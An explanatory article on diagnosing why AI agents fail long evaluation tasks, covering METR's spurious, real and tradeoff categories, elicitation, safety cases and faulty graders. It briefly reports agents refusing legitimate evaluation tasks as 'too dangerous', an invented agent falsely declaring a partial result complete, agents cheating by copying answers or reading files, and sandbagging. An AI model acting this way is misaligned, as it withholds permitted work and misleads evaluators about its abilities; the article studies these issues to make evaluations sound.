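# Classifying why AI agents fail long tasks from their transcripts

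## What a failed run records and why its cause matters

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly takes actions through tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and reads the results until it stops or reaches a limit. Evaluators measure what agents can do by giving them tasks, some of which take a skilled person many hours, and marking each attempt as a pass or a fail. A fail mark doesn't identify the cause. The model may lack an ability the task requires, or the attempt may have failed for an incidental reason, such as a broken tool, a faulty marking script, a refusal or an answer submitted too early. To tell these cases apart, evaluators read the transcript, a step-by-step record of the attempt, either themselves or with the help of a second language model. They call this transcript analysis or log analysis.

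The cause of a failure affects how to read any published score. It matters most in tests for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, because a developer may cite a low score as evidence that a model is safe.

### The parts of a run

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a run into inputs, execution and outputs.

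The inputs are everything the agent has before it acts. They are the task instructions, any standing instructions to the model, the scaffold (the prompts, tools and control code that turn a model into an agent), and the starting state of the environment. The environment is usually an isolated computer where the agent can work without affecting anything outside it.

During execution, the agent runs in a loop. At each step the model writes some text, often including reasoning, and usually calls a tool. The tool's output or error message goes back to the model, which takes the next step. Runs range from a handful of steps to thousands. The loop ends when the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

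The outputs are the agent's submission and the grading. A grader may compare the answer with a stored one, run tests on the agent's code, or use another language model to judge the work. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the grader is also a source of error, since a brittle matching rule can mark good work as a failure.

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) has a worked example with all of these parts. It is a cybersecurity evaluation using Cybench, a benchmark of 40 puzzles in which the agent must find a hidden string, the "flag". The agent had a Linux container, tools for running Bash and Python, and up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per run. The grader checked only whether the submitted flag was correct. The agent attempted each puzzle ten times, for a total of 400 runs.

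### What the transcript keeps and leaves out

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes its transcripts in *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*. A transcript typically contains the initial instruction, the agent's commentary, its tool calls and the tools' outputs. Many are as long as a novel.

Dubois and colleagues note that access to the model's reasoning depends on the model and the set-up, and that only some logs record file operations, network requests or the grader's score. The benchmark, the scaffold and the company that serves the model may each add instructions, so a reviewer may not know exactly what text the model received. These gaps limit which causes of failure a reviewer can identify. For example, if the record ends at the submission, a correct answer that the grader rejected looks the same as a wrong one. Kirgis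 and colleagues therefore want every log to include the grader's input, rubric and decision.

### An invented run

The following transcript is invented and contains no reasoning text. The agent's task is to reproduce a published analysis of household electricity use by running a script that comes with the data, and to save three values: the number of households, their mean consumption and a regression coefficient for income.

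| Step | Agent's action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the files and opens the instructions | A data file, a script and a note that "all required packages are installed" |
| 2 | Runs the script | Error: no module named `statsmodels` |
| 3–6 | Runs `pip install statsmodels` four times, without changes | Connection timed out, each time |
| 7 | Writes a short script with `numpy`, which is installed | 2,418 households; mean 311 kWh a month |
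| 8 | Saves these two figures and leaves the coefficient blank | File saved |
| 9 | Submits with the message "Task complete: the results file reproduces the analysis" | Grader: fail, one value missing |

The agent stopped with 96% of its token budget unspent. A reviewer could name any of four causes:

1. The environment lacked a package that the instructions promised, and the agent had no network connection through which to install it.
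2. The agent repeated a command that had already failed and did not look for another route, although `numpy` is enough to fit a regression.
3. The agent stopped early and declared a partial result complete.
4. The model does not know how to fit the regression without the missing package.

The log directly supports the first three causes. METR (2024), a research organisation that evaluates advanced models, classes a missing resource as a task bug in its guidelines on elicitation. The same guidelines class giving up with plenty of budget left as a fault in how the model tends to behave, of a kind that a little training or a better scaffold can often remove. Dubois and colleagues treat repeated calls to the same failed tool as a sign of incoherence in the agent. The log has no evidence on the fourth cause, because the agent never attempted the regression by hand, but a reader who saw only the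 word "fail" might well conclude that the model cannot do regression.

The cause we choose from these determines what we can conclude about the model. METR calls a failure spurious if its cause is easily fixed and reveals little about underlying ability, real if it comes from a limitation with no obvious fix, and a tradeoff if a fix for this task might harm performance on others. The missing package is plainly incidental. The four identical install commands are harder to classify, since a more capable agent would have worked around the obstacle, and coping with obstacles is part of what long tasks test.

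### What a score compresses

The most common summary of an evaluation is the success rate, the share of runs that pass. Evaluators usually calculate it for each task and then average over tasks, so an agent that passes three of six runs on one task and none of six on another has a success rate of 25%. Repeated runs are necessary because results can vary widely between attempts even with the same agent and prompt, as METR found.

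An average pass rate counts every failure the same way, whatever its cause. UK AISI examined 6,390 runs by agents built on nine models, on 71 offensive cybersecurity tasks. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and another set off the model provider's policy-violation detector in 30%. Both can lower a pass rate for reasons other than hacking skill. Scores in the Cybench evaluation were unexpectedly low, and when Dubois and colleagues read some of the low-scoring transcripts, they found agents that had declined key steps as "too dangerous".

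Even after a reviewer finds what went wrong in a run, the cause can remain ambiguous. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that on AssistantBench and CORE-Bench, the final answer broke an explicit instruction in over 60% of failed runs. The models may follow instructions poorly, which is a limitation worth measuring. Or the benchmark's instructions may conflict with the scaffold's, a problem that the same paper found can confound results.

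For long tasks, evaluators often convert success rates into a 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in skilled-human time, at which an agent succeeds half the time according to a fitted curve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Skilled contractors attempt most of the tasks, and the geometric mean of their successful times gives each task its length. The agent then makes six runs at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve that predicts success from length. With time on a logarithmic scale, such a curve has the form

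p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. With h at two hours and b at 1, the curve predicts 80% success on half-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work unattended, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. METR reports that an agent built on GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at roughly a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A task that an agent always fails is a good place to look for a fault in the set-up, although the agent may instead lack the skill to do it. METR tries to catch such faults early by adjusting the scaffold on a small development set of tasks before the main runs,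 and it often has to restart runs when the infrastructure breaks.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

Elicitation means using prompts, tools, scaffolding or further training to get a model to show the ability it has. Under-elicitation means that the measured score is lower than the model could reach with reasonable effort of this kind. Under METR's guidelines, the score should reflect what the model could do with moderate further elicitation, because a thief might fine-tune a stolen model, and many users will try prompts that the evaluator did not.

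Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe the resulting asymmetry in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. Completing a task shows that a model can do at least that much, but when it fails, better scaffolding or training might still have produced a success. In their main example, the first result greatly understated how well GPT-4 Turbo could exploit buffer overflows, a common class of software flaw. The model exploited 5% of the flaws in the original set-up of the benchmark, CyberSecEval 2. With a new scaffold from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it had several attempts.

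A success proves an ability only if the agent used it, and Kirgis and colleagues cite cybersecurity agents that found the flags in online write-ups. A failure is some evidence of inability, but how much depends on how well the test elicits the ability. As an invented example, suppose that an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to have an ability or lack it, and that a model without it always fails. If the test would elicit the ability nine times in ten, a failure lowers the probability that the model has it from 50% to about 9%. If a poor scaffold would let the ability show only four times in ten, a failure lowers the probability only to 37.5%. Evaluators rarely know which of these situations they are in. Barnett and Thiergart go further and argue that there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation is optimal, so evaluations cannot set an upper bound on a model's abilities.

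Safety arguments nevertheless rely on failures. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expects early safety cases for advanced models to argue mainly from inability, meaning that the system is safe because it stays below certain capability thresholds. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out such an argument for cyberattacks. The template requires a separate claim that the evaluators did not under-elicit the model. To support this claim, evaluators should revise prompts, training and scaffolds on development tasks until they see no more spurious failures and further work brings little gain. An independent reviewer should then receive the transcripts of individual runs and a report on the elicitation. The argument must also rule out sandbagging, in which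 a model deliberately underperforms.

How much elicitation is enough depends on the threat. Goemans and colleagues accept limited efforts when the concern is an unskilled attacker, but ask for the best available methods when the attacker is sophisticated. Barnett and Thiergart accept that for misuse, evaluators need only outdo the people who might misuse the model, but they consider autonomous systems a harder problem because these might use abilities that no human tester found. In its example protocol of March 2024, METR says that if a developer's own team cannot elicit much more in a month, that is moderately good evidence that others will not make huge gains without a large effort, though the team may have missed a simple trick. METR also asks that someone read every run that scored below the maximum and determine why it fell short.

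According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Appendix 3.2 of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to use elicitation that is at least state-of-the-art, minimises under-elicitation, and matches the capabilities of potential misusers.

### Measuring how well labels agree

If a safety argument depends on the causes that reviewers assign to failures, the reliability of those labels must be measured separately. For example, Kirgis and colleagues studied τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark of 50 simulated customer-service tasks, and asked whether faults in the benchmark, such as a wrong answer key or an ambiguous instruction, explained the agents' failures. The researchers found a fault in 25 tasks. GPT-5, working from a written rubric, flagged 35 tasks, including 23 of those 25. The researchers considered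 the other 12 sound.

- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a classifier flags: 23 of 25, or 92%.
- Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged: 13 of 25, or 52%.
- Cohen's kappa is agreement corrected for chance, (observed − chance) / (1 − chance): GPT-5 and the researchers agreed on 72% of tasks where chance would give 50%, so kappa is 0.22 / 0.50 = 0.44.

The chance figure comes from how often each party flags a task. The researchers flagged 50% and GPT-5 flagged 70%, so random labels at those rates would agree 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 50% of the time. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Raw agreement can mislead because it includes agreement by chance. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with the researchers on 80% of tasks and with GPT-5 on 80%, but kappa is 0.60 for the first pair and 0.54 for the second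 because both models flagged about two-thirds of the tasks and so would agree more often by chance.

In a safety evaluation, low sensitivity leaves incidental failures in the score, which makes a model look less capable than it is, while low specificity means that some of the agent's own failures are wrongly classed as incidental. Both rates also assume that the researchers' labels are correct. Here the researchers checked the tasks by hand only after the models had labelled them, which may have drawn their judgements towards the models'.

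## How spurious failures are separated from real ones

METR's elicitation guidelines of March 2024 give reviewers shared definitions for labeling failed runs as spurious or real, based on how easily someone could fix the failure. Evaluators correct spurious failures, even in the final test, but leave real ones uncorrected. Under METR's protocol, they remove spurious failures on development tasks before running the agent on the test tasks. In AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), a podcast interview, METR's Beth Barnes contrasted this approach with a benchmark, which is usually just a data set.

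### Spurious, real and tradeoff failures

A spurious failure meets three criteria:

- It is unrelated to the model's underlying level of ability.
- A relatively small amount of training data, some further work on the scaffold or a bug fix would remove it.
- A fix that works for one kind of task would work for nearly all others.

An agent may refuse a hacking task on ethical grounds. METR classes such refusals as spurious because it expects that a small amount of fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) would remove them. The refusal does not show whether the model could have carried out the attack.

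A real failure is a limitation that has no obvious fix and that the model might not easily learn to overcome. METR's examples include wrong reasoning about a difficult technical concept and trouble using information from earlier in the run. METR also includes failures that come from an unsophisticated scaffold rather than a missing ability in the model, if better tools would take a lot of work to identify or build.

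A tradeoff failure has an easy fix for the task at hand, but the fix may do harm on other tasks. Suppose an agent checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens before it finishes. Telling it to check less would help on this task but would cause new failures on a task where one small slip ruins the result.

METR applied the three categories in its later evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Trained annotators picked out the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs, and METR classed 78 of these mistakes (51%) as spurious, 68 (45%) as real and 6 (4%) as tradeoffs. Because these were the agent's own mistakes, the spurious ones were mainly behaviour that looked easy to correct, not crashes or broken graders. METR also described the categories more simply than in the guidelines. A spurious mistake has a fix that works for any task, while the fix for a tradeoff is specific to the task.

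### Six sources of spurious failure

METR divides spurious failures into bugs and underperformance by the agent. Bugs can be in the agent's code, the task or the infrastructure that runs the evaluation. Underperformance can come from the model's disposition (how it tends to behave), its tools or gaps in its knowledge. In the table below, the tooling example comes from METR's evaluation of GPT-4o and the others come from METR's guidelines.

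| Source | Example | A fix that carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition | The agent declines to do online research because "as a language model" it supposedly can't use the internet | A little fine-tuning |
| Tooling | The model fills a tool call with so much blank space that the run breaks | Error handling in the scaffold |
| Knowledge | The agent doesn't know the current date | A line in every prompt |
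| Agent bug | The agent's code cuts off part of the task description | Corrected code |
| Task bug | The automatic scoring is wrong | A corrected grader |
| Infrastructure bug | A wrong time limit ends the run too soon | The intended limit |

METR always counts bugs as spurious, but it counts underperformance as spurious only if it has a universal fix. For example, if the agent's browser fails to display an important part of one particular web page, METR lists the failure as a tradeoff, even though it looks like a bug, because special code for that page would fit the agent to the test without improving it in general.

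METR divides failures caused by missing knowledge in a similar way. It treats a failure as spurious if the agent didn't know how its own tools work, because an evaluator can fix that by adding the same paragraph to every prompt. A failure is real if the agent lacked a fact that only one task requires, since no single paragraph could cover all such gaps across the test.

### Checks on the agent's behaviour

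Dispositions are the difficult part of the scheme, because a bad habit and a missing skill can look alike in a transcript. METR says that spurious failures of this kind should have three properties:

- An attentive person who can follow complicated instructions could spot the failure and put it right, even without expertise in the field or familiarity with the task.
- With training, GPT-4 could learn to recognise such failures reliably.
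- The failure appears several times, and mostly in the same direction.

The check with non-experts helps to rule out a lack of specialist skill as the cause of a failure. If someone who knows no cryptography can see that the agent never opened the file it was supposed to decrypt, then cryptography was not the obstacle. The direction of an agent's errors also matters because a constant bias needs only a constant correction, such as a reminder to expect difficulty if the agent always underestimates it. METR treats errors about token costs as real if the agent sometimes guesses too high and sometimes too low, since no such reminder would help.

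METR's evaluation of GPT-4o includes a small test of whether a model can identify when an agent has suddenly jumped to a conclusion that its earlier reasoning did not support. METR gave GPT-4 Turbo the message history and asked whether the last action followed from it. GPT-4 Turbo recognised the mistake in all 20 cases. This is encouraging, but a classifier with a true sensitivity of only 86% would still get 20 out of 20 about one time in twenty. All 20 cases contained the mistake, so the test gives no estimate of specificity, and a model that flagged every action would have scored just as well.

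Using GPT-4 for this check ties the definition to the models of early 2024. A stronger model can identify subtler mistakes, possibly including reasoning errors that METR would class as real. If an evaluator uses a newer model, more failures may therefore pass the check even though the agent under test has not changed.

### Giving up on an approach and giving up on the task

METR classifies a failure as spurious if the agent abandons the task, or attempts only an easier version of it, with plenty of its token budget left. If the agent instead drops one particular approach too easily, without trying to fix its mistakes, METR classifies this as a tradeoff failure.

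Spurious failures differ from real ones in whether one fix would suit all tasks. METR assumes that the agent should maximise its expected score by the time its budget runs out, and unused tokens are worth nothing in the evaluation. An agent that submits a result certain to fail has no chance of success, so trying again cannot lower its expected score. "Keep working while you have budget and no good answer" is therefore good advice on practically every task, and a scaffold that displays the remaining budget can deliver it.

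No fixed rule determines whether an agent should work for another hour on a failing program or start again, because the answer depends on the program. METR lists giving up too early and pursuing an unpromising strategy for too long as a tradeoff. Instructing the agent to persist would reduce the first fault but increase the second, and METR mentions such overcorrection as another source of failures.

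The two kinds of giving up can be hard to tell apart, for example when an agent drops its only approach and submits a guess in the same step. A reviewer can check how much budget was left and whether the agent tried or even mentioned an alternative. The distinction also depends on tokens being free up to the limit. A company that pays for each token may prefer an agent that abandons hopeless work early, so for that company the behaviour is not obviously a fault.

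### The criteria applied to the invented run

In the invented run, a package was missing and four attempts to install it timed out. The agent then submitted two of the three required values with 96% of its token budget unused.

The missing package is a task bug. According to the instructions, all required packages were present, so the agent did not receive the task as written. The bug is unrelated to the model's ability, the evaluator can install the package with one command, and a routine check for missing packages would help on every task. The missing package would be part of the test if the instructions had not included this guarantee and the evaluator had wanted to see how agents cope with a badly maintained computer.

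The four identical install commands are harder to classify. METR lists repetitive behaviour among spurious habits, but it lists continuing too long with an unpromising strategy among tradeoffs. A reviewer can decide between them by asking whether a fix would also help on other tasks. A rule against repeating a failed command would have saved three steps here, but it would do harm on tasks with an unreliable network, where a connection that times out sometimes works on the next attempt. This suggests that the repetition is a tradeoff. It also did little damage, since it used a small part of the budget and the agent then computed two values by another route. A reviewer naming the most important mistake in the run, as METR's annotators did for GPT-4o, would choose a different one.

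Stopping early is a better candidate, and the three checks on behaviour apply to it. A non-expert can see that the results file has a blank where the instructions ask for a number, without knowing what a regression coefficient is. A model could probably learn to notice that the blank contradicts the message "Task complete". The reviewer needs other runs by the same agent to see whether it regularly stops too soon or sometimes uses up its whole budget on needless polishing.

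The remaining possibility is that the model does not know how to fit a regression without the missing package. METR would count this lack of technical understanding as a real failure. A hint about the right `numpy` function would help on this task but on few others. The transcript contains no evidence either way. Installing the package would not settle the question, because the supplied script would then run and the agent could pass without fitting the regression itself.

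METR's scheme therefore gives two separate grounds for calling the run spurious, the missing package and the early stop. The rubric that Kirgis and colleagues wrote for the airline benchmark would lead to a different verdict. Their procedure asks about the agent before it asks about the benchmark:

1. If the run did not fail, stop.
2. If the agent clearly broke the written policy, the benchmark is not to blame, so stop.
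3. If the agent ignored a core requirement of the user's request, and ambiguity cannot explain this, stop.
4. Otherwise, look for a conflict between the answer key and the policy or the database, or for an ambiguous instruction.
5. Blame the benchmark only if the agent did its part and such a fault best explains the failure.

In the invented run, the agent left out a value the instructions required. A reviewer who adapted this rubric would stop at the third step and never consider the missing package.

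METR separates problems that are easy to fix from those that are not, whoever is at fault, while Kirgis and colleagues use this rubric to separate faults in the benchmark from faults in the agent. Readers who compare published figures need to know which distinction the evaluators used. METR classed 51% of GPT-4o's main mistakes as spurious, and Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 50% of the airline tasks. These percentages are nearly equal, but the first is a share of an agent's mistakes and the second is a share of tasks.

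### How firm the division is

METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". When it published the guidelines, it had not yet run a full evaluation with this method, and it had not confirmed by experiment that the types of failure are natural clusters or behave as it expects. If the clusters are natural, small fixes should turn many spurious failures into successes and leave most real failures unchanged.

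Much of the uncertainty lies in the word "easily", since how easy a fix is depends on who is making it and how much time they have. In an overview of its evaluation resources, METR hopes that a small team could manage the recommended elicitation within a month, once the team is set up and has some experience. For GPT-4o, METR knew of no simple intervention that would substantially improve the agent, where "simple" meant taking a few hours to implement. A failure that takes two weeks to fix would count as easy to fix under the first standard but not the second.

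Access to the model matters as well as time. Someone who has stolen a model's weights, the numbers that define it, can fine-tune it until it no longer refuses. A refusal that is trivial for the thief to remove may still be a serious obstacle for a customer who can only send prompts and has to find wording that gets past it. METR's guidelines allow for a stolen model, so they lean towards judging a refusal by how easily a thief could remove it.

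Whether a failure counts as real also depends on what evaluators know at the time. METR concedes that if another team tried 100 strategies, one might bring large gains within a week. It asks evaluators to vouch only that no known approach would predictably do so. A failure can therefore be reclassified from real to spurious when someone finds a fix, even though the model and transcript haven't changed. For this reason, a list of real failures does not show the limit of a model's ability. METR found that OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini did not exceed the best public model it had evaluated, but it could not confidently put an upper bound on their capabilities.

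Misclassifying failures can bias the result in either direction. METR also warns that some fixable limitations may never appear as a specific failure. For instance, a model might plan slightly worse on every task than it would after more training, and a reviewer who looks for one mistake per run could miss this.

### The label depends on the claim

A run that ends at its token limit may have failed for any of several reasons. The categories in METR's guidelines cover at least four:

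| Why the agent ran out of tokens | METR's category |
|---|---|
| The evaluator set the limit too low by mistake | Spurious (infrastructure bug) |
| The agent chose a plan that it could have known was unlikely to fit the budget | Spurious (disposition) |
| The agent checked every step at length | Tradeoff |
| The agent misjudged the cost of its approaches, sometimes too high and sometimes too low | Real |

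A limit can distort a result even when it works as the evaluator intended. Kirgis and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack benchmark with a tight token budget. If the benchmark is meant to measure a general capacity for such attacks, a budget that stops the agent early makes the score a poor measure. The score is accurate if the aim is to measure one model with one scaffold and one budget, but it may not predict performance under other conditions. They also cite an analysis of cybersecurity evaluations in which performance kept rising with the logarithm of token use, up to 50 million tokens.

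This example belongs to a wider scheme, which Kirgis and colleagues built by reading hundreds of agent logs and comparing what they found with reports from METR, AISI and other evaluators. They organise threats to an evaluation by the inference that each one undermines:

- Internal validity is whether the score reflects the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure. Broken tools, faulty grading and refusals push the score too low, while leaked answers and exploited graders push it too high.
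- External validity is whether the ability carries over to real use. Threats include scaffold limitations, token and time limits, and obstacles that stop every agent.
- Safety evaluation asks whether the agent acted acceptably along the way, for example without charging a customer the wrong amount.

The two schemes classify some events differently. METR counts it as a task bug when an online service detects bot-like behaviour and blocks the agent, because the human testers did not have this problem. Kirgis and colleagues list CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out, under external validity. An evaluator should remove the puzzles to measure how well a model plans and reasons, but should probably leave them in to measure whether an agent could do the job on the open web, where it would encounter them.

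The scheme also makes distinctions that METR's three categories don't. One coding agent may fail because of a small syntax error and another because it deletes an entire branch of a project's code. A reviewer could class both failures as real, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that they carry very different risks.

Scores that are too high need the same scrutiny. Kirgis and colleagues describe an agent that was instructed to run scripts to reproduce a figure from a scientific paper, but "reproduced" it by reading text files instead. If the agent in the invented run had copied the missing coefficient from a readme file, the grader would have recorded a pass without any evidence that the agent could do the analysis. METR calls such cases spurious successes and recommends stricter conditions for correcting them, because a developer could make a model look safer by dismissing its successes.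 It advises evaluators to alter and rerun a task only if the code has a clear bug or a new human attempt shows that the task is significantly easier than they had thought.

How such runs are scored can largely determine a result. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure and at more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. The higher estimate is beyond the range METR considers reliable.

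The UK AI Security Institute's later *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* offers two possible definitions of an "issue" in a transcript. The first keeps the earlier idea of a spurious failure, which would disappear with slightly more elicitation. The second is broader and covers any property that affects which claims about capability the results can support. Under this definition, evaluators may need to consider the threat they are modelling and how the results feed into a risk assessment.

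The definitions give different results when a problem is serious but hard to remove. One model in the institute's study refused so persistently that the researchers could not say whether it could solve the tasks it had not attempted. Those refusals are an issue for the capability claim even if they would take months to overcome. A leaked answer is also an issue for the claim, but it cannot be a spurious failure because it produces a success.

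The UK AI Security Institute adds that its data did not show which problems would be fixed by different prompts, a different scaffold or a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals). A transcript can show that an agent refused or stopped early, but to test whether a modest change would have led to success, evaluators have to make the change and run the agent again.

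## Failures caused by tools, tasks and graders

A fault outside the agent can make a run fail at any point from the first instruction to the final grade. Some faults leave an error message in the transcript, but a reviewer can find others only in the task files, the grading code or the model provider's records. The table lists the main faults in roughly the order they can affect a run.

| Fault | Trace in the transcript | Evidence outside it |
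|---|---|---|
| Instructions cut off | The prompt ends abruptly, if the log holds the text the model received | The original task file |
| Contradictory instructions | Two incompatible demands, often far apart | The grader's rule for which one counts |
| Missing package | An import or installation error | A list of what the environment should contain |
| Blocked or overloaded service | A time-out, a CAPTCHA or an empty reply | The service's status and the provider's request log |
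| Time, step or token limit | No submission, or a hurried one | The configured limit and the recorded reason for stopping |
| Crash | No submission | The logs of the machine that ran the agent |
| Ambiguous specification | A reasonable answer in an unexpected form | The stored answer |
| Wrong reference answer | Usually none | The stored answer, checked against the task's own data and rules |
| Over-strict grader | Usually none | The grading code |

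### Conflicting instructions and leaked answers

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* describes a conflict between the scaffold's instructions and those of AssistantBench, a set of questions that require research on live websites. The benchmark told agents to return an empty answer if they could not find the information, while the scaffold told them to return an answer anyway and set a "success" field to false. An agent built on Claude Opus 4 had to find the smallest house sold in Prince Edward Island during a certain period. On the last of its 20 steps, it followed the scaffold's instructions by setting the field to false and explaining at length what it could not confirm. The grader counted the explanation as an attempted answer.

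Cases like this lowered both accuracy and precision (the share of attempted answers that are correct). A reviewer can see the whole conflict in a transcript that includes the scaffold's instructions, but has to read the grading code to learn that the grader ignored the "success" field. AssistantBench also told agents not to guess, and some models took this so literally that they withheld answers even after finding the right information.

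Conflicting instructions don't always change a result. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) describes scanners (language models that read transcripts with a written rubric) for four kinds of benchmark fault. Human reviewers then graded the severity of each suspected fault from 0 to 3, with 3 for faults that affect whether runs pass. In KernelBench, which tests whether models can write code for graphics processors, one prompt limits the response to the final code, and another requires code that compiles and is fully functional. The mismatch may have caused occasional failures, but the reviewers rated it only a potential fault.

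An agent's inputs can also leak test data. The official repository of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, includes an agent whose prompt contains worked examples. The leaderboard researchers spent about $1,000 running this agent before their transcript analysis revealed that the examples came from the test set, and they discarded all the results. The examples were visible in the prompt, but someone had to compare them with the test set to recognise the leak.

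### Tool errors and environmental barriers

Tool errors often occur in both failed and successful runs. The leaderboard project included 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks. The researchers had GPT-5 label 1,634 transcripts from AssistantBench, SciCode (scientific programming) and CORE-Bench (reproducing the results of published papers from their code). One label marked tool-use failures, such as a call that returned an error. Another marked environmental barriers, such as a crashing browser, an unavailable file or a package the agent could not import.

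| Benchmark | Tool-use failure: failed runs | Tool-use failure: successful runs | Environmental barrier: failed runs | Environmental barrier: successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 32% | 25% | 56% | 2% |
| SciCode | 98% | 100% | 44% | 28% |
| CORE-Bench | 90% | 84% | 40% | 11% |

On SciCode and CORE-Bench, agents ran into tool errors in almost every run and often succeeded anyway, so an error message in a failed run is weak evidence that the error caused the failure. Kirgis and colleagues cite the leaderboard paper and other work for the claim that tool-use errors account for more than 50% of failed tasks in many evaluations. The figures above support a weaker claim, that such errors occur in most failed runs on two of the three benchmarks.

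Barriers separate failed runs from successful ones much better, though part of the difference comes from how barriers and success were defined. On AssistantBench, GPT-5 was told to flag a barrier only if the run ended without a final answer, so a flagged run was almost certain to fail. On SciCode, agents solved fewer than 10% of the full tasks, so the researchers counted a run as successful if it passed any subtask. A run could therefore hit a barrier on one subtask and still count as a success by passing another. The researchers manually checked GPT-5's labels for instruction-following and verification, but not for barriers. They also could not determine whether removing a barrier would have led to success or only to the next error.

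A missing package is one of the easiest faults to find because the error message usually includes the package's name. Kirgis and colleagues report that the research lab Transluce raised performance on a cybersecurity evaluation by 10% just by installing Python packages missing from the default set-up.

Failures caused by rate limits, which cap the number of requests a customer can send to a model provider, are harder to detect. If the scaffold neither retries the request nor reports the error, the evaluation records the failed run as a wrong answer. The transcript may show only that a reply is missing, so the evaluator needs the provider's request log to find the cause.

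Some changes to the model being served do not appear in the transcript. The leaderboard researchers found that Together AI, a model provider, had replaced DeepSeek R1 with a newer version under the same name on the day that version was released. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to other providers, could by default send one call to a 4-bit copy of a model and the next to a more precise 8-bit copy. A reviewer who finds an odd mistake in such a run may attribute it to the wrong version of the model.

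### Runs that stop without an answer

When a transcript simply stops, a limit, a crash and a lost connection to the provider can all look the same. The leaderboard rubric for AssistantBench inferred a crash by elimination. GPT-5 was to flag a run if it had no final answer and the agent had neither repeated the same failed navigation nor reached its limit of 20 steps. One flagged run ended when the Chromium browser crashed after a navigation error and the agent lost its context. Elimination works only if the criteria rule out every other cause. A silent rate limit would also meet these criteria, so a recorded reason for stopping is better evidence.

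Some scaffolds tell the agent how many steps it has used, and the agent's remarks then show how the step limit affected it. The agent searching for the house said it was on its final step and would finish with the information it had. This is evidence that the limit ended the search, but not that more steps would have produced the answer.

Limits can also exaggerate small differences between agents. Suppose one agent needs 18 steps for a typical task and another needs 22. With a limit of 20, the first passes most tasks and the second fails most. With a limit of 30, their scores are about equal. Kirgis and colleagues make the general point that when most failures come from interrupted runs, small gains in efficiency can produce large differences in accuracy.

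### Ambiguous specifications and strict graders

An agent can do the work correctly and still fail because the task did not specify the form of the answer. Mohl and colleagues found that many CORE-Bench tasks require an exact match with a stored answer but do not say how many significant digits to report. In another task, the agent has to report the colour of a line in a graph. The stored answer is "blue", and the grader rejects "light blue" and the numerical code for a matching colour. The transcript of such a run shows a reasonable answer marked as a failure, and a reader cannot tell why without seeing the stored answer.

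In SWE-bench Verified, the agent has to fix a real software bug from a written report, and hidden tests check the result. Mohl and colleagues found several fixes that solved the reported problem but failed because the tests relied on unstated details, such as a directory name.

Ambiguity in a task is easier to see in a transcript when the agent notices it. In one task from CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on websites with known flaws, the agent had to upload the content of a secret file in the format `{'file_path': 'file_content'}`. It obtained the content and sent it with the literal label `file_path`. The server replied that the upload had succeeded. The agent then reread the instruction, sent the content again with the file's actual path as the label, and passed. If it had stopped after the first upload, the transcript would have shown the agent obtaining the content and the server confirming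 the upload, but the attempt would have been marked as a fail. The reviewers still rated this task a potential fault rather than a clear one.

Stored answers can also go out of date. Kirgis and colleagues report that over half the tasks in Online Mind2Web, which uses live websites, changed in some way within a year. A transcript may contain the page the agent saw, but a reviewer also needs the date and source of the stored answer to tell whether the agent or the benchmark was wrong.

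Kirgis and colleagues report that a scoring bug in HCAST, a collection of METR tasks, caused Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance to be underestimated by 16%. They take the figure from a METR post and do not specify whether it refers to a success rate or a time horizon, so it cannot reliably be used to adjust either. When METR (2026) revised its suite of 170 tasks in January, it removed 15 and changed the definitions of 40 others, usually because the task had a confusing description, had a scoring error or was easy to game.

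The other error was in CORE-Bench. Kirgis and colleagues report that overly strict confidence intervals for numeric answers led to a 17% underestimate of Claude Opus 4.5's score. Sayash Kapoor, who worked on both the leaderboard and the paper by Kirgis and colleagues, first announced the result in a December 2025 post, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. He credits the improvement to Nicholas Carlini replacing the leaderboard's scaffold, CORE-Agent, with one that used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and to the team fixing "a few grading errors". The website AIGazine gives the score as 78% under automatic grading and 95% after human review, so the 17% is a difference in percentage points.

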